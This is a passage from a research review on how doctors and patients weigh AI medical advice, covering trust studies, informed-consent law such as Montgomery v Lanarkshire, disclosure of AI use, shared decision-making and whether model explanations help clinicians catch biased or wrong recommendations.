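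Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on how often they reached the right diagnosis. Among the other doctors, the label had no significant effect on either the ratings or the diagnoses. Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. Of the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other doctors.

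Accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance, and the study could not measure how far the advice moved the doctors because they gave no first answer. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could also have missed a small effect of the label. A large effect seems unlikely, especially since doctors in the 2026 experiment on AI consultations also adopted advice at nearly the same rate under either label. Human advice does not always succeed either, as the nurse in Festor's simulated ward found.

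Doctors' stated opinions of AI advice vary more from study to study. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with a similar design, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so AI errors could not have lowered the ratings. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of many such studies, also found a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Experts thought less of AI than non-experts did in four of the five studies that measured attitudes, but they followed its recommendations less often in only four of the eleven that measured clinicians' behaviour.

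### What the public thinks of AI answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in the journal NEJM AI) reports a study in which 300 members of the public judged doctors' and AI-generated answers to medical questions. The questions and the doctors' answers came from HealthTap, an online health service. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other answers, which four physicians sorted into high and low accuracy.

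In the first of three experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In the second, a different group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
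| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the less accurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last row could be due to chance.

People's failure to recognise the weaker answers is worrying, but the comparison with doctors is less damning than it looks. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes", so the category could include answers that none of them considered wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak benchmark. Hedrih (2025) notes in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors tend to write on such forums voluntarily and may not give their most thorough answers. Some of their answers contained typing errors and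 broken sentences, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's.

These participants did not know who had written the answers, so their ratings show how they responded to the writing, not whether they trust machines. In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had really written them. The label usually made little difference, except that people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them.

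*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar preference. People rated advice as more reliable and empathetic when they thought it came from a human, although the differences were only about 0.3 standard deviations. Advice attributed to a human working with AI did no better than advice attributed to AI alone. A doctor who mentions that she consulted an AI may therefore lose a little of her patient's confidence, even if her advice is unchanged. Landrum (2026) found that clinicians are still more credible than AI overall, but that people who are sceptical of medical authority may view AI advice more favourably.

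### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Patients have to choose between human and machine advice when the two openly conflict. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having had a scan for lung cancer. Everyone read a radiologist's report, and three of the four groups also read an AI's. Low-risk reports gave a 1–2% chance of cancer and advised repeating the scan in six months, while medium-risk reports gave a 5–15% chance and advised a further scan immediately.

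| Who advised an immediate scan | Followed the radiologist's advice | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|
| No one (radiologist only, no AI) | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| No one (radiologist and AI agreed) | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Only the AI | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Only the radiologist | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Madanay and colleagues report that people were less likely to follow a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI did. They also rated that radiologist lower and were less willing to recommend them to family and friends. People did not respond this way to a radiologist who advised more testing than the AI did.

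The last column, calculated from the same figures, compares the two advisers. When only the AI advised an immediate scan, the share of people who chose one was 15 percentage points higher than when both advised waiting. When only the radiologist advised it, the share was 28 points higher. The AI's advice clearly had an effect, but the effect of the radiologist's advice was nearly twice as large.

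People may simply have wanted to be careful. Missing a cancer is worse than having an unnecessary scan, so a warning from either the AI or the radiologist is a good reason to look again. People who generally like doctors to do everything possible were especially likely to disagree with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did.

The man with prostate cancer would face a similar conflict if the software recommended surgery and his urologist recommended surveillance. The software's advice might make surveillance harder for the urologist to defend, even apart from what a jury might think if the cancer later spread. But the cautious option in Madanay's experiment was only another scan. A man who knows how often surgery causes erectile dysfunction may be much less willing to choose surgery just to be safe.

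Disagreement can also affect how patients see the doctor. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 people an online session about stress with a "Dr. Alex", who then offered to get a second opinion from an AI. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a human doctor, and he recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. When the AI disagreed with him, participants felt the medical question was more uncertain and trusted him less as a result. When it agreed, they found his recommendation more credible but thought him lazier. Penn State links seeming lazy to disagreement, but the paper's abstract and an earlier version, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*, both link it to agreement.

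The experiment had no group that received a second opinion from another human, so it cannot show whether disagreement from an AI is more damaging than disagreement from a colleague. According to Penn State, disagreement created more uncertainty among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, which hints that the source matters.

The most direct evidence about men like the one in the running case comes from a survey of 110 men under surveillance for prostate cancer (Chai, Abraham and colleagues, 2026, *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*). On a 10-point scale, their median trust was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. But when they imagined an AI recommending what to do, only five said they would outright reject advice to have treatment, and only four said they would outright reject advice to continue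 surveillance.

Without checking it first, none of the men would accept an AI's recommendation for treatment, and only three would accept one for surveillance. The most common response was to consider the advice and then ask a doctor. The men had already chosen surveillance, which may have made them warier of advice to have treatment. They were also probably more engaged than most patients, since the researchers recruited mainly through a newsletter about surveillance and estimated a response rate of only 5.5%.

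The men were predicting what they would do. A man who intends to check the AI's advice may still arrive at his appointment half persuaded to have surgery. If his urologist has consulted the same software, asking the urologist is not an independent check.

### When a machine's advice counts for more

Machine advice outweighed human advice most clearly in Logg's experiments, where participants were estimating something they knew little about, had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and were comparing it with other amateurs. A patient at home who compares a chatbot's answer with strangers' comments on a forum is in much the same position. If he has seen the chatbot get something wrong, Dietvorst's results suggest that he may trust it too little, even if it is still the better source.

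The claim that people give a machine's advice more weight than a human's is much weaker when the human is a doctor. Patients say they trust doctors more than AI, and Madanay's participants responded more to the radiologist than to the AI, though only in an imagined situation. Accuracy can reverse the preference for doctors, as it did in Longoni's experiments.

There is little evidence that doctors give advice more weight because it is labelled as coming from an AI. Nagendran's study shows that an AI's recommended dose can change what doctors prescribe, and Gaube's suggests that the same advice from a human expert would have about as much influence. However, Gaube studied diagnoses, and the result might be different for treatment doses. Researchers could check this by repeating the label test with intensive care doctors choosing doses, and comparing the weight of advice under each label.

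Even if people gave advice the same weight whether it was labelled as a machine's or a human's, software could still influence more decisions than any colleague. A doctor consults a colleague about some patients, but a model can make a recommendation for every one. Gaube and colleagues add that doctors typically ask a colleague after first looking at the case themselves. Software can show its answer before the doctor has formed a view.

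## What happens to the patient's own choice?

A urologist can oversee a model well and still leave her patient without a real choice. She can confirm that the software used the right PSA result, that its predictions are accurate and that surgery is a sound treatment for this man, all without asking him what he wants. If three options have been narrowed to one before the appointment, her oversight ensures only that the remaining option is medically sound.

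### The same consultation twice

Suppose first that the screen shows only his test results. The urologist tells him that his cancer has not spread and that he has three reasonable options. She asks what worries him most. He says he is afraid of the cancer spreading but would hate to lose his sex life. She explains how surgery and radiotherapy would each change that risk, and their possible side effects. He asks whether he could start with surveillance and have treatment later. She says many men do, and he goes home to talk to his wife.

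Now suppose that the software processed his record the night before and recommended surgery, so the hospital's booking system gave him an appointment with a surgeon instead of a joint clinic, where he would also have met a radiotherapy specialist. The urologist checks the inputs and agrees with the recommendation. She tells him that surgery looks like the best option and explains the operation carefully, including the risks of leakage and erectile dysfunction. He asks how long he will be off work. Surveillance comes up only when he asks what would happen if he did nothing, and he signs the consent form without anyone having mentioned radiotherapy.

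The second urologist made no technical mistake, and the man even heard about the main risks. But he heard about them as drawbacks he would have to accept with a treatment someone had already picked, when they could have been his reason for picking another.

A urologist who has seen the AI's recommendation can still ask the patient about his priorities before she mentions it. But when she has ten minutes and the recommendation is already on her screen, it is easier to present it first.

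### What informed consent requires

In 1972 a US federal appeals court held in *Canterbury v Spence* that true consent is "the informed exercise of a choice", which requires a chance to weigh the options and the risks of each. A doctor must tell the patient about the dangers of the proposed treatment, the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment. Most American courts that had considered how much doctors must disclose had required only as much as other doctors usually disclosed. The Canterbury court rejected that standard because it let the profession decide how much patients would know, and instead required doctors to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

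British law reached a similar position in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because she believed that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this was against their interests. The baby was injured at birth. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

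The last part of that test protects people with unusual priorities. It also limits what software can do, because the court said doctors cannot reduce materiality to percentages. A program that lists every risk above 5% could leave out the one this man cares about most.

The UK Supreme Court said a doctor should explain why she thinks one option is medically preferable, after making sure that the patient knows the case for and against each. She does not meet her duty by "routinely demanding" the patient's signature on a consent form. The second consultation probably fell short of this standard, because the urologist never mentioned radiotherapy, which was a reasonable alternative.

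The law gives less protection when the disagreement is about which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not told a man with chest pains that anti-inflammatory drugs were a possible treatment, and he later died of a cardiac arrest. The UK Supreme Court found that she was not negligent, because a responsible body of doctors would have agreed that the drugs were not a reasonable option for him. In the court's example, a doctor starts with ten possible treatments and rules out six. If responsible medical opinion supports her, she need not mention those six, but she must discuss the other four, and also no treatment if that is reasonable.

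Software could easily take over the step from ten options to four. The court called this step an exercise of clinical judgement, and a doctor who sees only the shortlist has exercised no judgement about the missing treatments. She might still avoid liability if other doctors would have ruled out the same six. The man with prostate cancer has some protection, because guidelines recognise all three of his options and a doctor would struggle to defend leaving one out. A patient whose best option is new or disputed has less protection, since he may never learn that a program removed it.

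A patient who loses his choice may also have no legal claim. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor is liable for failing to disclose a risk only if the risk materialises and disclosure would have led to a different decision. A man who has surgery without really choosing it therefore cannot sue over the lost choice if he recovers well. The court preferred to judge the second condition by what a prudent person would have decided, because a patient's own testimony may reflect hindsight.

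The patient with sepsis often cannot give consent and then depends on the doctor's judgement. Both courts allow doctors to treat someone who urgently needs care and cannot decide, though the American court added that doctors should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. The British court also made an exception for patients who make it clear that they would rather not discuss the risks.

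### Must the doctor mention the software?

These rulings concern what a doctor says about treatments and do not settle whether she must also disclose that software shaped her advice. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen considered almost the same prostate case. His imagined doctor recommends prostate surgery because of an AI's analysis and explains the operation at length, but never mentions the AI. Cohen concluded that existing US law would generally not make her liable for the omission. He thought the case for a duty to disclose was stronger if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if the doctor gives it an outsized role, or if its purpose is to cut costs.

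One argument for his conclusion is that doctors don't normally list the textbooks, lectures and colleagues behind their advice. The comparison works well for a program that reminds the urologist of a guideline, but less well for one that has chosen a treatment by optimizing for a goal the patient may not share.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argued that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose their use of machine learning. He also warned that compulsory disclosure could help others avoid accountability when someone misuses a system. This is a serious risk if disclosure means one more line on a consent form, because a hospital could then claim that the patient had accepted the software's mistakes.

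Di Palma and colleagues take the opposite view, but they make disclosure depend on whether AI materially influenced the decision. They consider its influence material when its output is a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritising an option, or for deciding how urgent care is. A program that ranked surgery first would count, unlike a spelling aid. They want the doctor to explain what the system contributed, whether it changed her proposal, which limitation matters for this patient and how she checked the result.

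Their proposal seems right for the prostate case, mainly because it would give the man information he could use. He learns nothing about surveillance if the urologist says only that she used AI. But if she explains that the program ranked surgery first because it counts only the cancer's progression, he can easily say that he cares about something else too.

Doctors may be tempted to keep quiet about using AI because patients might trust the advice less. That is uncomfortably close to the reasoning of Montgomery's obstetrician, who withheld a fact because patients would act on it. Still, some patients may reject good advice because of the word "AI", so how a doctor explains the software matters.

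According to Di Palma and colleagues, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their healthcare and leaves decisions to medical professionals. They think the law calls for a meaningful explanation within the ordinary consent discussion but does not require a separate form for every use of AI.

### Refusing AI and asking for a second opinion

A competent adult can refuse surgery, but it is less clear whether they can refuse the use of AI software and still have the surgery. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons included the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about AI's effect on healthcare as a whole.

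This right would be easy to honour in the prostate clinic, where the urologist can close the program and discuss the same trial results. It would be much harder on a ward where software continuously monitors every patient for sepsis, because the hospital would have to keep staff who could do the same work unaided. If the software is good, a patient who refuses it may also get worse care. He could still reasonably refuse, provided he knows about that risk.

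A patient may also refuse for other reasons. Di Palma and colleagues advise doctors to find out whether the patient disagrees about the facts or the values, objects to the use of his data, distrusts automation or wants care without AI. A man who says he doesn't want a computer choosing his treatment may be happy for it to estimate his risks.

A second opinion is easier to provide, but it should not come from a urologist who uses the same program. The man would learn more from a radiotherapy specialist, who knows a different treatment well and is likely to have different habits. Asking the program to reconsider is worse than asking a urologist who uses it. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models in which the question "Are you sure?", with no new clinical information, lowered overall diagnostic accuracy because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the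 reverse.

### What patients say they want

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults about six imagined medical decisions, including whether to have a lung biopsy and whether to accept sepsis treatment for a relative in intensive care. For each participant, the recommendation came from a doctor alone in two scenarios, a doctor using a risk calculator in two, and a doctor using AI in two. A risk calculator is a simple formula that turns facts such as age and smoking into a probability.

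The table gives odds ratios, with the risk calculator as the baseline. An odds ratio of 0.59 means the odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 41% lower than with the calculator.

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with risk calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to follow the recommendation | 0.88 (0.75–1.04) | 1 | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) |
| Trusted the recommendation | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) | 1 | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) |

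People trusted the doctor alone most, but more of them preferred the calculator than any other arrangement for five of the six decisions. For depression, slightly more people preferred the doctor alone. Only 18–21% preferred a doctor with AI for each decision. AI therefore had a large effect on trust but a small effect on what people said they would do.

The survey's wording may explain part of this. Rossi and colleagues told participants that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". They acknowledge that these definitions probably influenced the answers. The survey also ran in June and July 2024, and people have gained much more experience with AI since then.

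The survey also provides little evidence about informed choice. Each scenario offered one recommended step, and participants said how likely they were to take it. A patient who follows advice more readily does not necessarily understand it better, and if nobody has told him the alternatives, his willingness may make an informed choice less likely.

How a doctor uses AI also affects trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the public in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of a retinal image, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. When the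 AI suggested a diagnosis, people also felt somewhat more strongly that the care overlooked what was unique about them. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis. The suggestion lowered trust when she looked at it alongside the image, but not when she assessed the image herself first. In their written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, which seems to be much the same concern that researchers have about automation bias. However, a doctor can form her own view first and still tell the patient about only one treatment. The patient may then have good reason to trust her judgement but still not have made a choice.

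*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 interviews with transplant patients in Germany, 21 of them with a relative or other supporter taking part. The patients' hospital was testing a model that predicts the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. Participants in 30 interviews said they would trust their doctor more than the AI on final treatment decisions, and participants in none of the 36 favoured the AI.

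In 22 interviews, interviewees wanted the AI to be part of shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient compare the options and agree on one that fits the patient's informed preferences. They imagined it supporting the doctor and patient without having a vote. One supporter wanted to look at the computer during the appointment so "that both the doctor and I see the same thing". In the second prostate consultation, this would let the man read "Recommended: surgery" for himself, and he could then ask what other options were listed.

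One participant, a 38-year-old woman, said she would want the doctor to check whether she had understood and agreed, then added, "But I don't think I will be asked that." In 31 interviews, participants felt they knew too little about how such systems work. Sassi and colleagues suggest a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine, covering the system's purpose, data, limits and accuracy for different groups, and who is accountable for the final decision. They have not tested whether patients would read or understand it, and participants described hopes and fears more than experience.

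The same lack of confidence appears in Switzerland. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 hospital patients and 21 professionals who work with medical AI. Many patients saw AI as inevitable and too complex for them to influence. Some planned to rely on their doctors, and others treated AI as something to accept or reject as a whole. Neither response involves comparing treatments. *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship* (2023) makes the related point that adding AI to the consultation could encourage paternalism instead of shared decisions. Adding AI helps patients only if they can interact with it or at least discuss it.

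### Does AI improve shared decisions?

Nobody has a reliable average figure for how much AI helps or harms shared decision-making. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to June 2025. Its results cover 78 studies, although its abstract gives the number as 66. Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies, 18 were reviews and only six were experiments.

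Researchers can pool results only from studies that test similar tools and measure the same outcome. An earlier review of 39 publications could not do this because it combined trials with prediction models, interviews, plans for future studies and theory. Di Palma and colleagues, who describe that review, add that much of the research measures accuracy, ease of use or workload. In another review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids clear and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors. Both groups could be right, since a patient can find an aid clear even when it omits an important risk factor.

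The most encouraging experiment is a randomised trial by Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), described here from Giorgetti and colleagues' account. It enrolled people with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. One group received educational material. The other used a decision aid that combined education with questions about their preferences and AI estimates of their likely outcomes. People who used the aid felt better informed, more involved and more in control of the decision.

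The trial shows that a tool that uses AI can support a patient's choice, but it cannot show how much the AI contributed. Most of the benefit might have come from the questions about preferences, which can also be asked on a paper form. Di Palma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI tools with well-designed decision aids that do not use AI, as well as with usual care.

In a related tool for joint replacement, patients rate how much pain relief they want, how much time they could take off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. The program then sets out the risks and benefits for each person. Giorgetti and colleagues also describe a system that compares the side effects of treatments with the concerns a patient enters. It uses explicit rules, so a doctor can see why an option moved up or down.

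A questionnaire for prostate cancer could ask the man, a week before his appointment, how he feels about leakage, losing erections, repeated biopsies and living with an untreated cancer. The urologist could start the consultation from his answers. A chatbot could explain the three options in language that suits him and help him prepare questions. Giorgetti and colleagues report that such tools may narrow the gap in knowledge between patient and doctor, but warn that they can also mislead people by giving them incomplete information. A questionnaire can also limit the patient's choice. If it never asks about biopsies, a man who dreads them may not realise that this is a legitimate reason to choose differently.

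Asking patients for their preferences is very different from predicting them. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies in which many systems used records or population data to predict what patients value, but few helped patients work out their own priorities. Prediction may be useful for the unconscious patient with sepsis, as one piece of evidence alongside any advance instructions and what the family says, but the man with prostate cancer can say what he prefers.

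### Is oversight aimed at the wrong person?

Ji's objection that oversight research neglects the person affected mainly concerns decisions that may transform a life, are hard to reverse and leave people thinking about the life they didn't choose. People facing such decisions often don't have settled preferences. Following the philosopher L. A. Paul, Ji points out that some experiences change what a person values, so nobody can fully judge them in advance. A man cannot know how much leakage or an untreated cancer will bother him until he lives with it. In what Ji calls the illusion of opting, a ranking presented with confidence can hide that uncertainty and make a future look like his own choice before he has had time to question it.

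The second prostate consultation supports the central claim. The urologist checked everything she was responsible for checking. More training in automation bias would not have helped, because the recommendation contained no error to catch.

But the argument leaves out how much doctors already have to consider the patient. Consent law starts from the patient's right to decide, and Montgomery won her case because her doctor had denied her that right. However, the duty to inform the patient falls on the doctor, who may not know which options the software removed. Patients cannot check how the operator screens options, so someone needs to oversee that screening as well as the doctor's conversation with the patient. The patient with sepsis has little protection beyond careful oversight by the doctor.

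It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. Surgeons, relatives and appointment letters steered patients' decisions before software did. Ji replies that AI can compress many slow, competing influences into one fast, coherent path, and that people with few trusted advisers are most at risk. This is plausible, since a man whose brother is a doctor will probably hear about radiotherapy whatever the AI recommends, whereas a man who lives alone may not. But a good chatbot might equally help the second man most, because he might have no one else with time to answer his questions.

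Ji proposes that AI systems should disclose what they cannot predict and suit the circumstances of the people they affect, and that institutions should preserve and repair the alternatives that a recommendation closes off. Repair is limited in prostate cancer because removing the prostate cannot be undone. A man on surveillance can usually have surgery later, though he accepts some risk that the cancer will spread first. A model that compares only final outcomes does not count keeping this option open as a benefit of surveillance. The urologist can point this out, and it may matter a great deal to someone who does not yet know what he wants.

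The illusion of opting is hard to study because the person may feel that he chose freely. A doctor can still look for signs of it. Di Palma and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan and the reasons for it in his own words. Before booking the operation, the urologist could ask the man which treatments he turned down and why. If he can't name any, she should go through the options again before he signs.

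## Does explaining a recommendation help people judge it?

Experiments give only weak support to the hope that software can help doctors spot faulty reasoning by explaining its recommendations. Most of them have tested explanations of the model, which leave out much of what a person needs to judge its advice. Regulators and developers have hoped that explanations would be a quicker safeguard than going through every option again, which a busy clinic may not have time to do. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

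### One recommendation, explained two ways

Suppose a woman with pneumonia develops sepsis, and her blood pressure is falling. The software recommends up to a litre of fluid over the next four hours and one vasopressor. A model explanation describes what in her record or in the model produced that advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, showed doctors four kinds, based on explanations they had used with real dosing models. With invented details for this patient, the four might look like this:

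| Model explanation | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Influential inputs | Blood pressure, lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), urine output, heart rate, age |
| Similar cases | The three past patients whose records most influenced the advice |
| Expected gain over alternatives | This plan scores slightly higher than the next best |
| Predicted change in mortality | Risk of death falls from 17% to 13% |

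A contextual explanation would help the doctor compare the plan with the alternatives:

| Contextual explanation | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Alternatives | More fluid and no vasopressor. Not evaluated: a little fluid first, then a vasopressor only if she does not respond; comfort care |
| Likely outcomes | Of similar patients, 4 of 32 on the recommended plan died in hospital, and 5 of 30 on more fluid alone |
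| Goal | Fewest deaths during this hospital stay |
| Evidence | Old intensive care records, in which doctors chose the treatments |
| Uncertainty | One more death on the recommended plan would almost close the gap. The model has no data on how well her heart is pumping |

The two kinds overlap, because the expected gain and the predicted mortality also compare treatments. But a doctor who reads that the risk falls from 17% to 13% cannot tell that the figures are based on nine deaths among 62 patients. The list of influential inputs helps her even less. She already knows that low blood pressure matters in sepsis, and she might well see the same list beside a dangerous dose. She can act on the note about the heart by examining the heart with ultrasound before she gives a litre of fluid.

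### Tests with clinicians

Older studies of model explanations were mostly discouraging. Explanations did not stop the clinicians in Jacobs's 2021 study from following poor antidepressant advice, and they made little difference to the doses in Nagendran's 2023 experiment. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a study with 116 participants, found that explanations made clinicians trust the AI more and feel surer of their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

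In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a bad model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states why patients were in respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

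About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For a model biased by age, the heat map highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
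|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have helped a fair amount or not at all. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than without AI.

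A heat map shows only where the model found its signal, which helps explain why trained clinicians missed that a pneumonia prediction was based on a collarbone. To discover the bias, a clinician had to work out that the model was using bone density to estimate age, and age to predict pneumonia. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

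Eye-tracking recordings from Festor's simulated ward suggest that doctors may not use explanations to look for errors. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one spot. Doctors averaged 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, but a study of 19 doctors is too small to rule out a real increase.

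The test was also a somewhat unfair measure of whether explanations help. For each patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who read them closely would not have found reasoning specific to the unsafe dose.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital will therefore learn little about whether its doctors use a tool's explanations by asking whether they like them.

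Some results are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the benefit did not depend on their experience. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so anything that made participants trust the AI more would have raised their accuracy. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

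The research is weak overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Another of the eight was rated the most rigorous in the review, but it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction in 118 people who were not clinicians.

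### Experts and the public

A doctor can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but most patients have much less to compare it with. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups on photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging the photographs without the AI.

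| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did when the AI was right, and lowered it by 6.5 points more when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding the explanation raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so people who read written explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, though a difference that size could be due to chance. A developer who measured only average accuracy might conclude that the explanations had helped people judge the AI, when they had mainly led people to follow it more.

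In one written explanation, the AI justified a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by stating that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was irregular, but so are some harmless moles, and a person without medical training would not know that irregularity alone is not enough to diagnose melanoma. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, people relied on its written explanations more than on heat maps or similar images, and the difference was more noticeable when the explanations were poor. Zewe adds in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that people found vague explanations more convincing.

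The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming up to three possible diseases from a photograph. The AI raised the accuracy of their first answer by 21.5 percentage points, and its errors barely lowered their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, but for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

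That is plausible, but the doctors' results are weaker evidence for it than they look. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong suggestions could hardly lower their accuracy. The public's accuracy started at 69.7% and could fall much further.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. This is better evidence that experience protects people from over-relying on AI, because both groups faced the same cases. However, the researchers called people "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong. A student who rejected the AI's diagnosis but named another wrong disease could therefore count as deferential.

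Written explanations seemed to help doctors in one way. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without any AI. This could matter because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors' accuracy improved least with written explanations and most with the prediction alone, but that difference could also be due to chance.

A patient who consults a chatbot at home is more like the members of the public in the first experiment. If the man with prostate cancer reads three fluent paragraphs in favour of surgery, he may arrive at the clinic with a firm view and little idea of what they left out.

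### Why explanations can fail

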